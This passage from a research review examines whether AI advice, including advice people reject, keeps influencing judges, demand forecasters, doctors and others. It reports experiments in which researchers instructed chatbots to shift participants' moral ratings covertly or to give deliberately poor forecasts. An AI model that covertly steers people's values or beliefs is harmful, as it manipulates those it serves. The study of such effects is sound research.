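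Maryland courts use worksheets that convert the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, and the people filling them in sometimes added up the points incorrectly. A worse crime usually leads to both a higher recommendation and a longer sentence, so it is hard to tell whether the recommendation itself affected the sentence. A mistaken recommendation differs from the correct one for reasons unrelated to the crime. Bushway and colleagues therefore used these errors in a 2012 study to test for that effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study among the evidence from court records that judges are prone to anchoring.

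However, a judge who follows a worksheet without noticing the mistake has accepted bad advice, which is automation bias. To detect residual influence, researchers would need to check whether judges who departed from the mistaken range still gave sentences that leaned toward it.

The US Supreme Court has recognised that a recommendation can shape a sentence that departs from it. Federal judges must calculate a recommended sentencing range but may go outside it. In Peugh v. United States (2013), the Court said that when a judge starts from the range to explain a departure, the range is still in a real sense the basis for the sentence. The Court gave this as one reason for barring judges from using a harsher range adopted after the crime.

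That kind of influence is deliberate, because the law requires judges to start with the range. An AI's recommendation could play a similar role if courts required judges to explain every departure from it. Judges would then have to address the AI's figure in their written reasons even when they thought it was wrong.

### Why the experiments and the trial seem to clash

The results from the hypothetical cases and from Dane County conflict less than they seem to. In the hypothetical cases, information that judges had to ignore cut the conviction rate from 49% to 20% and nearly tripled the average damages award. In Dane County, advice that judges were free to use changed about one decision in eighteen.

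The forbidden information differed greatly from what judges would otherwise have thought. The consultant's admission destroyed his case, and $10 million was more than ten times the control group's average award. In Dane County, the recommendation usually matched what the judge would have decided anyway. The COMPAS experiments show how much this difference matters, since altered scores substantially changed people's ratings, while genuine scores had no detectable effect on people's accuracy.

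The trial also recorded a choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Such a choice can hide a shift in judgment, as happened with the pathologists judging tumour cells. Damages and prison terms are numbers, so they reveal even a small shift.

Real cases also contain more information than hypothetical ones, including other people's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite earlier research suggesting that bail judges relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's request. A printed score may have little further effect. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that the extra information in a real case might weaken the effect of a settlement demand, but they expect judges would still struggle to disregard such a prominent number.

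The trial's design may have hidden some influence as well. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. She may have wanted to treat all defendants consistently, and so ignored the scores even when she had them. Or she may have learned from the scores which kinds of defendant are rated risky, and applied this to cases without a printout. Either way, the two groups of cases would look more alike than if one judge had always had the scores and another had never had them.

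The error could also be in the opposite direction. Raji and Liu suggest that judges may stop responding when they see too many high-risk warnings, so a judge who saw the scores in every case might pay less attention to them than one who saw them in half. They also note that the early data came from a single judge, so the 5.6-point effect may be due as much to that particular judge as to the risk scores.

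The most important possibility for residual influence is that the judge learned from the scores. If scores she dismissed in some cases affected how she saw defendants in other cases, the trial would have counted that effect as part of her normal judgment.

The trial can't show how much a modern AI would influence judges either. The printout was a page of scores with some background on the defendant's record. A system that presented arguments for its recommendation would give judges reasons to remember as well as numbers, and in the hypothetical cases judges had more trouble setting aside facts than numbers.

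### What is missing about overridden cases

In the first 1,891 cases from Dane County, judges with the printout went against its recommendation 232 times. Any leftover effect of rejected advice would appear in these cases, but the trial can't show what the judges would have done in them without the printout. Comparing them with the 284 cases in which judges without the printout disagreed with the formula would repeat the sorting error, because the printout had probably already changed judges' minds in the cases where they disagreed least.

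The same problem affects a comparison from Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, about 14% of offenders reoffended when the risk tool recommended an alternative punishment and the judge agreed, compared with 26% when the judge jailed the offender anyway. The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, takes this as evidence that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges probably jailed the people who seemed most dangerous to them, so that group might have reoffended more often whatever the judges did.

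A judge's rate of agreement with a tool also does not measure its influence on her. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release defendants less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. But a lenient judge would often agree with such recommendations without reading them, and a strict judge who rejects most of them might still set lower bail because of them.

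Some researchers have studied overrides, but they asked whether the overrides were correct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in a large American city. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm led to more missed court dates and new arrests than following it would have. If most overrides are mistakes, any remaining influence from the rejected advice would often improve the decision, as it would have for the ear doctors who wrongly rejected the AI's diagnosis.

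Angelova and colleagues also found that the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These judges were reacting to a shocking event rather than to advice, so the finding shows only that an earlier case can affect judges' later decisions.

Rejected advice in the Dane County cases might also have influenced decisions that Imai and colleagues did not analyze. They considered only bail, but judges could also order monitoring, drug testing or no contact with a particular person. A judge who rejects a recommendation of cash bail might release the defendant on a signature bond but add monitoring because the score worried her. The trial would count her decision as a rejection of the advice, even though she might not have ordered monitoring without the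 score.

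## Forecasters who adjust or overrule a model's number

Companies soon find out whether a sales forecast was right, feedback that courts rarely get on their sentences. Researchers can therefore check whether a person who overruled a model was right to do so. In principle, they can also check whether any remaining pull toward the model's number helped or harmed her forecast.

Most organisations forecast sales in two steps. Software extrapolates from past sales, then an employee called a demand planner accepts the number or changes it, perhaps because she knows about a promotion next month. Some companies now use AI for the first step. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied a process with a third step, in which a supervisor chooses between the AI's forecast and the planner's revision. AI may also be able to do the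 second step, since *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language model that revises the first forecast. Economists also use their own judgment to adjust the forecasts of macroeconomic models.

### What planners change

The best-known evidence comes from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. An earlier article on the same project, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), reports that planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. Planners at a retailer changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week. Many changes were tiny, as if planners wanted to show they were doing their job.

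At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones. In more than a third of upward changes, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if planners had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. They blame optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. Large changes helped more than small ones, probably because planners risk a large change only when they have good information.

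In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. The planners showed little sign of making good use of information the software lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) reported a retail field experiment in which human changes to AI forecasts helped most when the forecast horizon was long and uncertainty was low.

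### Whether the new number still leans on the model's

These results show whether planners should have overruled the software, but not whether its number still influenced them when they did. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software predicts sales of 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. If she would have predicted 700 without the software, she moved halfway to its number, giving it a weight of 0.5. If she would have predicted 650 anyway, the weight is 0. The company's records are the same in both cases.

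Outcomes make up for some of this missing information. With enough forecasts, a researcher can estimate b in this equation:

outcome − model's forecast = b × (changed forecast − model's forecast)

If b is 1, planners' changes are the right size on average. If the model's number leads planners to make smaller changes than they have good reason to make, sales will tend to move further in the direction of the change than they forecast, and b will be above 1. If their changes are too large, b will be below 1.

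Several studies suggest that people's adjustments and forecasts are too extreme. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, cites a laboratory study in which people moved further from a good statistical forecast than they should have. He also cites a 1990 study of financial analysts, whose earnings forecasts were 54% too extreme one year ahead and 117% too extreme two years ahead. Those figures correspond to b values of about 0.65 and 0.46. If the analysts had stayed too close to earlier figures, their forecasts would not have been extreme enough. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether economists' judgments persist from one forecast to the next.

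Forecasters who adjust too far from the model's number may still have been pulled toward it. The planner who comes down from 700 to 650 has moved toward the software's number, even though 650 is still above sales of 580. The value of b therefore shows whether final forecasts are too close to the model's, but not whether the model influenced them.

Anchoring alone also doesn't easily explain the small changes at the four companies. A change in the right direction that stops short of the outcome always reduces the error. If the small changes were mostly good corrections that forecasters made too small because they anchored on the software's number, they should have improved accuracy a little, but in the 2009 study they often reduced it.

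There is better evidence that forecasters use a number they should ignore, though that number isn't a model's forecast. Companies set a "service level", which is how often they want enough stock to meet demand. It affects how much they should order but not how much customers will want. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which this target influenced people's sales forecasts, even though they were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy. In the paper's new experiment with 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, a high target led people to forecast too much, especially during promotions.

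The judges who awarded more after reading an inadmissible settlement demand did something similar, but some forecasters may have done it deliberately. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of forecasters thought forecasting too little cost more than forecasting too much. The retailer's planners in Fildes and Goodwin's study often raised forecasts so that shops wouldn't run out of stock. Their upward changes increased the average error from 32% to 65%, but this isn't a fair test of their judgment because they weren't trying to predict the most likely sales.

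Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* that people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used advice from either source. Asking forecasters how they feel about algorithms would therefore not reveal a model's influence on them.

### A good AI assistant and a deliberately poor one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how much the quality of an AI's advice matters. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about the end of that year, with a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy. Some used a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Others used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group had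 a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Everyone had to consult their assistant at least once, and could use it as much as they liked after that.

The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4 Turbo for their own forecasts. The table shows the error in these forecasts, then participants' average error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Question | Good assistant's forecast | Poor assistant's forecast | Error, control group | Error, good assistant | Error, poor assistant |
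|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's computing power | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
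| All six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth than the poor one's on every question, yet people who used the poor one did just as well overall, and both groups beat the control group. The Bitcoin question strongly influenced this result. Many people apparently confused the network's computing power with Bitcoin's price and answered far too low, while the poor assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer. Without that question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the poor one, and all the differences were significant. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

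One proposed explanation is that discussing numbers with a capable model helped people think, regardless of how good its forecasts were. A simpler possibility is that people can learn roughly how large the answer should be even from a bad number. Someone with no idea how many flights operate in a day can improve her guess a lot by moving toward a figure that is 46% too high.

The poor assistant still seems to have made some forecasts less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues also calculated scores from medians, which wild guesses barely affect. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant's forecasts were all too high, so it may have pulled more sensible guesses upward while preventing some wild ones. But with the Bitcoin question included, its users had the lowest median-based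 error, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

The experiment didn't collect participants' forecasts before they saw the assistant's advice, and it grouped people who copied the assistant with people who ignored it, so it can't isolate those who rejected the advice. It also didn't warn participants that the poor assistant was unreliable.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small pilot, separately examined people who used a language model to check a guess they already had. Participants worked in teams of three but gave their own probabilities for events on the prediction market Polymarket. Ming scored them by the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, the models alone averaged 5.5, and the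 nine people who used a model to check a guess averaged 31.7.

A person has to be confidently wrong to score worse than 25. Consulting the model may have made these people surer of their guesses, and from Ming's notes they seem to have used it to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it. If some of them became surer of a guess that differed from the model's, that would be a residual influence. But Ming grouped people by how they had used the AI, so the nine may have been worse forecasters from the start.

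### AI forecasters and the best humans

By late 2026, AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In the summer tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

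In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness. The Metaculus result avoids that weakness because its professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

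Good Judgment also questions how independent the AI forecasts are. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. A person who has already seen the market price may therefore learn almost nothing new from the AI's forecast. If she moves toward it anyway, she gives the same price extra weight.

Human forecasts are becoming less independent of AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. This makes it harder to know what they would have predicted without AI.

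*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on these. Humans and AI can also be wrong together. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, so moving from one forecast toward the other would not have helped much.

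### Checking the pull against the outcome

Companies can measure whether an override helped by its "forecast value added", the error of the original forecast minus the error of the changed one. Raising a forecast from 600 to 650 when sales are 580 increases the error from 20 to 70, so the value added is −50. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, keeps the forecast from each stage so that companies can make this comparison. It also warns against ranking planners by their results, because some may get harder cases. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recommends logging overrides in a similar way and mentions a similar proposal for judges who override risk scores.

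To measure whether the leftover pull helped, a company also needs the planner's own forecast from before she saw the software's. If that forecast was 700 and the company sold 580, the pull that moved her to 650 cut her error from 120 to 70, though she would have done better not to override the software. If the company had sold 720, the same pull would have increased her error from 20 to 70. A company could find out which happens more often by asking planners for their own forecasts on a random sample of products before showing them the software's. The results would be less clear where a forecast changes sales, for example by prompting a marketing campaign.

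On most ordinary questions about world events, most people should now forecast more accurately on average if a leading AI's forecast influences them, even if they mean to resist it. Even the weakest model in Ming's pilot scored 7.1 on its own, compared with 14.7 for people without AI.

The pull toward a model's forecast is more likely to do harm when a person rejects the forecast because she has information the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a model that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. A forecaster who knows that the person has just broken his leg should ignore the model. A planner who has heard that a supplier is about to go on strike is in a similar position. But if the software's forecast already accounts for the strike, her correction counts it twice, and a pull toward that forecast would help.

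Regular outcomes may also teach people which information to ignore. Feddersen describes a 1998 experiment in which business students forecast a series of numbers using rumours. They quickly recognised the false rumours, which made them distrust new information only for a while. In a 2011 experiment, however, people kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time.

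## Follow-up studies after the AI has been taken away

Most of the experiments described so far ended while people still had the AI's advice in front of them or had only just read it. To learn how long an effect lasts, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. The studies that do this wait from a few minutes to ten months. Almost all concern advice that people followed or arguments that persuaded them, so they apply to rejected advice only indirectly.

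### Minutes later

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people repeat an AI's mistakes once it is gone. In the second experiment, 199 adults looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased (for some participants, the colours were the other way round). Half the participants saw a verdict, supposedly from an AI, above each of the first 60 pictures. The verdicts were right except on samples with 40% dark cells, which the AI always called diseased. Both groups then judged 25 more pictures without any AI.

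In this second phase, people who had worked with the AI misjudged the 40% samples 18% of the time, compared with 5% for people who had never seen it. In a third experiment, the screen showed participants when the AI was off. They misjudged these samples 37% of the time with the AI and still 33% of the time without it.

People who had worked with the AI seem to have learned a lower threshold for calling a sample diseased. If they had just stopped looking carefully and been slow to start again, they should also have made mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which are about as hard to judge as the ones they got wrong. In the second experiment, they got only 2% of those 60% samples wrong. They also applied the lower threshold to samples the AI had never judged, calling 58% of evenly split ones diseased, compared with 43% in the other group.

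Vicente and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 86 medical students and found a larger effect. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that students who had worked with the AI later misjudged 26% of the critical samples, compared with 1% for the control group. For evenly split samples, 76% of their answers matched the AI's bias, compared with 39% for the control group. Medical knowledge doesn't help with comparing numbers of coloured cells, so these results are weak evidence about doctors who have their own good reasons to disagree with an AI.

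All of the errors participants made after the AI was taken away could have come from people who had followed it, so these errors don't establish that rejected verdicts had a lasting influence. Many participants did notice that the AI made mistakes, including 58% of those who used it in the 2023 paper's second experiment, and participants went against its wrong verdicts about 65% of the time. But error rates varied so much from person to person (a standard deviation of 39 percentage points around a mean of 35%) that some participants probably followed nearly every wrong verdict while others followed almost none.

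### Answers that people usually refused

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the AI classified about 65% of all the sets as sad. Participants refused the AI's advice more often than they took it.

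When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. Yet their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for that set, drifted toward the AI's bias. They called 50% of sets sad before they had seen any AI answers and 61% in the last of six blocks with the AI.

The researchers also varied where the answers came from and where participants thought they came from, with about 50 people in each group:

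| Actual source of the answers | Source participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The best comparison is between the two groups that saw the AI's answers, because those answers were equally biased. Participants who thought the answers came from a person switched about half as often as the other group, and their drift was about 40% smaller. If accepted answers caused all of the drift, it should have been about 50% smaller, but groups of 50 people are too small to distinguish a 40% reduction from a 50% one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the answers people refused had any effect.

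The AI's agreement with participants may also have contributed to the drift. An AI that answers "sad" too often will confirm a participant's "sad" answers more often than her "happy" ones. She could then learn to answer "sad" more often even if she never switches to the AI's answer. Participants also used the AI throughout, so the results show only that the drift carried over from one set of faces to later ones. It may not last once the AI is taken away.

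In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and chose again from photographs of real people. They picked white men more often than before, while people who had looked at abstract patterns did not. Nobody had recommended a choice to either group, so following advice can't explain the change. But the people who saw the Stable Diffusion pictures had not rejected them either, and may have taken them as evidence of what financial managers look like.

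### Two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

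Two weeks later, 47 people returned. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 by the follow-up. Ratings of the acts people had discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Subtracting that decline leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, so the influence neither faded nor grew, although the paper describes it as strengthening over time. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, the effect went from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but only 26 people were in that comparison and the change after the first day was not significant.

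The design makes lasting effects look more likely than they are. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat them. That shift would appear at the first repeat and then persist, much like the pattern in the results. The neutral ratings would not reveal it, because on average they started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but comparing acts with the same starting rating would be a simpler check.

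Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so most of them probably never noticed an attempt at persuasion that they could have rejected.

### Months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In three experiments on political attitudes, people in Britain discussed policy questions by text with an AI or a human persuader or, as a control, chatted with an AI that avoided politics. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 of them, about 69%, responded after a median of ten months.

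The table sets the results beside those of the other follow-ups on persuasion, including Corbett and Tangen's experiment on misconceptions about psychology:

| Study | Delay | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, arguments for leniency (9-point scale) | 2 weeks | 0.47 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Corbett and Tangen (100-point scale) | 2 months | 36.6 | 20.8 | 57% |
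| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI (100-point scale) | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders (100-point scale) | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The four rows don't form a single forgetting curve, because people hear new arguments about government policy all the time but may not think about an invented manager's relative again until a researcher asks. The shares are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. For human persuaders, it runs from below zero to 1.9 points, which is also 26% of their original effect. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans after ten months, but its effect may not have faded more slowly than theirs.

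A single follow-up can't show when the AI's effect faded. If it shrank at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months and will soon be negligible. If it fell quickly and then levelled off, as the effect of random prices did in Yoon and Fong's experiment, the remaining 1.9 points could persist for years.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment on charitable giving, which tested both an AI and human fundraisers. Right after talking with the AI, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to a charity than the control group did. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

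A conversation that moved people by 12.9 points had an effect of 1.9 points ten months later, so advice that someone read once and rejected probably has a smaller lasting effect. Repeated advice might have more effect. A doctor may read an AI's advice every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Rejected advice might also have its largest effect some time after the rejection, because of what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive later as people forget why they discounted it.

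In the political experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for supported it by the end of the conversation. The rest resisted, but the paper doesn't report separately what they thought ten months later.

### Going back to a first answer

An effect can also end because someone gets different advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose among five ways of dividing a war's deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadets chose a third time.

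Thirty cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation. Twenty-eight of them changed it again after the second, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. This is weak evidence that an adviser's influence wears off, because the cadets who returned to their original answer did so immediately after hearing opposing advice. They might not have returned to it if they had only waited.

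The other 32 cadets are more relevant to rejected advice. The paper's figures imply that 26 of them kept their original answer throughout, and that six moved only after the second recommendation, toward sparing civilians. None of the 32 finished closer to the first recommendation than they began. However, a five-point scale can hide small shifts, some of these cadets may already have agreed with the first recommendation, and the study lacked a control group that received no advice.

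### Lost skill is a different effect

People may also do worse after an AI is taken away because they have lost practice or stopped trying. Leftover influence pulls judgments toward what the AI recommended, whereas lost skill leads to more mistakes in general and can occur even if every recommendation was right.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and a chatbot that already had the answers. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the chatbot for 11 problems solved 71% of the last three without it, compared with 77% for people who had never had it.

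That experiment also shows why people who choose to ignore an AI make a poor comparison group. Thirty-seven people had the chatbot available but said they didn't use it, and they solved 89% of the final problems. Ignoring the chatbot is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, although three easy problems beforehand had shown no significant difference.

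How people use the AI also seems to matter. In *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote one essay with or without AI, then another without it 15 to 20 minutes later. Those who had followed instructions to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes reasoned slightly worse in the second essay than those who had written the first without AI, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who had written down their own position before using the AI showed no such decline. The researchers describe the effect as immediate and do not claim a lasting loss of skill.

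Evidence over longer periods is weaker. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged news items in three sessions over a month. In each session, they talked to an AI about some items and right afterwards judged new ones alone. Their accuracy on these new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the AI, did not fall significantly. This suggests tiredness or short-term dependence, from which they partly recovered between sessions. The study had no group without AI, so the later items may also just have been harder for them.

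Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after they had begun using AI routinely. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the decline. They also reanalysed an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot and then scored about five points lower, out of 100, on an exam without it. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they used methods suited to the small number of classrooms.

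Rejecting an AI's advice should protect people from much of the loss of skill. A doctor who works out for herself why a dose is wrong is still practising her skill. But the AI's dose may influence her later judgment as much as if she had accepted it, because she has to think about it to reject it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines random exposure to advice, a record of who rejected it, and a delayed comparison with people who never saw it. An experiment with doctors could do so in four steps:

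1. Every doctor prescribes fluid for a set of written cases without help.
2. The researchers randomly assign half the doctors to see an AI's dose for each case, say whether they reject it, and prescribe again. The other half reconsider the same cases and never see the AI.
3. The researchers remove the AI and randomly assign each doctor to a final test on the same day, two weeks later or six months later.
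4. In that test, all the doctors prescribe without help, for disguised versions of the old cases and for new ones.

Wang and Baiocchi found that advice on one case can affect the comparison cases. Assigning doctors rather than individual cases prevents this. Testing each doctor only once after the AI is removed prevents an early test from reminding the doctor of the advice before a later one.

The final test also needs some cases where leaning toward the AI's advice is right and some where it is wrong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students could learn a hidden sign of disease while using an AI. In the unaided test, "positive" was the right answer for every case with the hidden sign, so a student who had learned the sign would have scored the same as one who had merely become readier to answer "positive".

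Random exposure doesn't fully solve the sorting problem, because the doctors still choose whether to reject the advice. The effect on everyone who saw it is a mixture:

overall effect = r × effect on those who rejected + (1 − r) × effect on those who accepted

Suppose the AI's doses are 40 millilitres an hour higher than the doctors' own, and two weeks later the exposed group prescribes 3 millilitres an hour more than the group that never saw the AI. The lasting effect on doctors who accepted the advice is unknown, but it is presumably between 0 and 40 millilitres an hour. If 95% rejected the advice, the effect on those who rejected it must be between 1.1 and 3.2 millilitres an hour. If 83% rejected it, which is the share of unsafe doses that doctors in the mock ward said they would stop, the effect could be between −4.6 and 3.6, so the researchers could not tell whether the rejected advice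 had raised or lowered doses.

The advice would therefore have to be bad enough for nearly every doctor to reject it, such as a dose calculated from the wrong body weight. Such an obvious error might influence doctors less than the plausible advice they usually reject. To study plausible advice, researchers could randomly make the AI's dose too high or too low by the same amount, then compare doctors who rejected high doses with those who rejected low ones. The groups might still differ, but researchers could measure that difference from the first prescriptions.

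Such an experiment would also need to be large. With one judgment per person, the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an immediate effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group. If the effect fades as much as the AI's political persuasion did, to about 0.03, detecting it requires nearly 18,000 per group. Giving each doctor many cases would reduce that number, but a sample of 47 people, as in the moral judgment study, would be far too small.

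A cheaper first step would be to use the data Hackenburg and colleagues have published to check whether people whose opinions didn't move right after the conversation had moved ten months later. Some of those people will have moved a little but, by chance, given an unusually low rating that day, so their later ratings would rise even without a delayed effect. The fair comparison is with people in the control group whose opinions also didn't move at first.

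## Tests of ways to limit the effect

Nobody knows how long rejected advice keeps influencing people, but researchers have tested ways to limit the influence of AI advice while people are using it or soon afterwards. They have changed when people see the advice, warned people about its errors, and withheld it from the person making the decision. If an AI is usually right, though, weakening its influence means that it corrects fewer human mistakes.

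### Judging before seeing the advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. About half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment (low, medium or high) without the rating on screen. The others judged each case before seeing the rating.

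In the third case, 66% of people who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong rating gave the answer that fitted the witness statements, compared with 37% of those who had.

Only 15 of the 76 people who saw the wrong rating first accepted it. Even if all 15 would otherwise have been right, they would explain only 20 points of the 29-point drop in accuracy. The remaining 10 or so points would have to come from people who refused the rating, although a gap that small could be due to chance. If the 15 would have been right only as often as everyone else, people who refused the rating account for more than half of the drop.

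However, 35 of the 61 people who rejected the rating changed it to "medium" rather than to the opposite verdict, so some of them may have partly followed the advice.

Judging first protected people only until they saw the AI's rating. Among the 74 people who judged first, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43% after they saw the wrong rating. The 43% was not significantly higher than the 34% among people who saw the rating before confirming or changing it. Only 10 of the 74 accepted the wrong rating, so at least seven others must have changed a correct answer to "medium".

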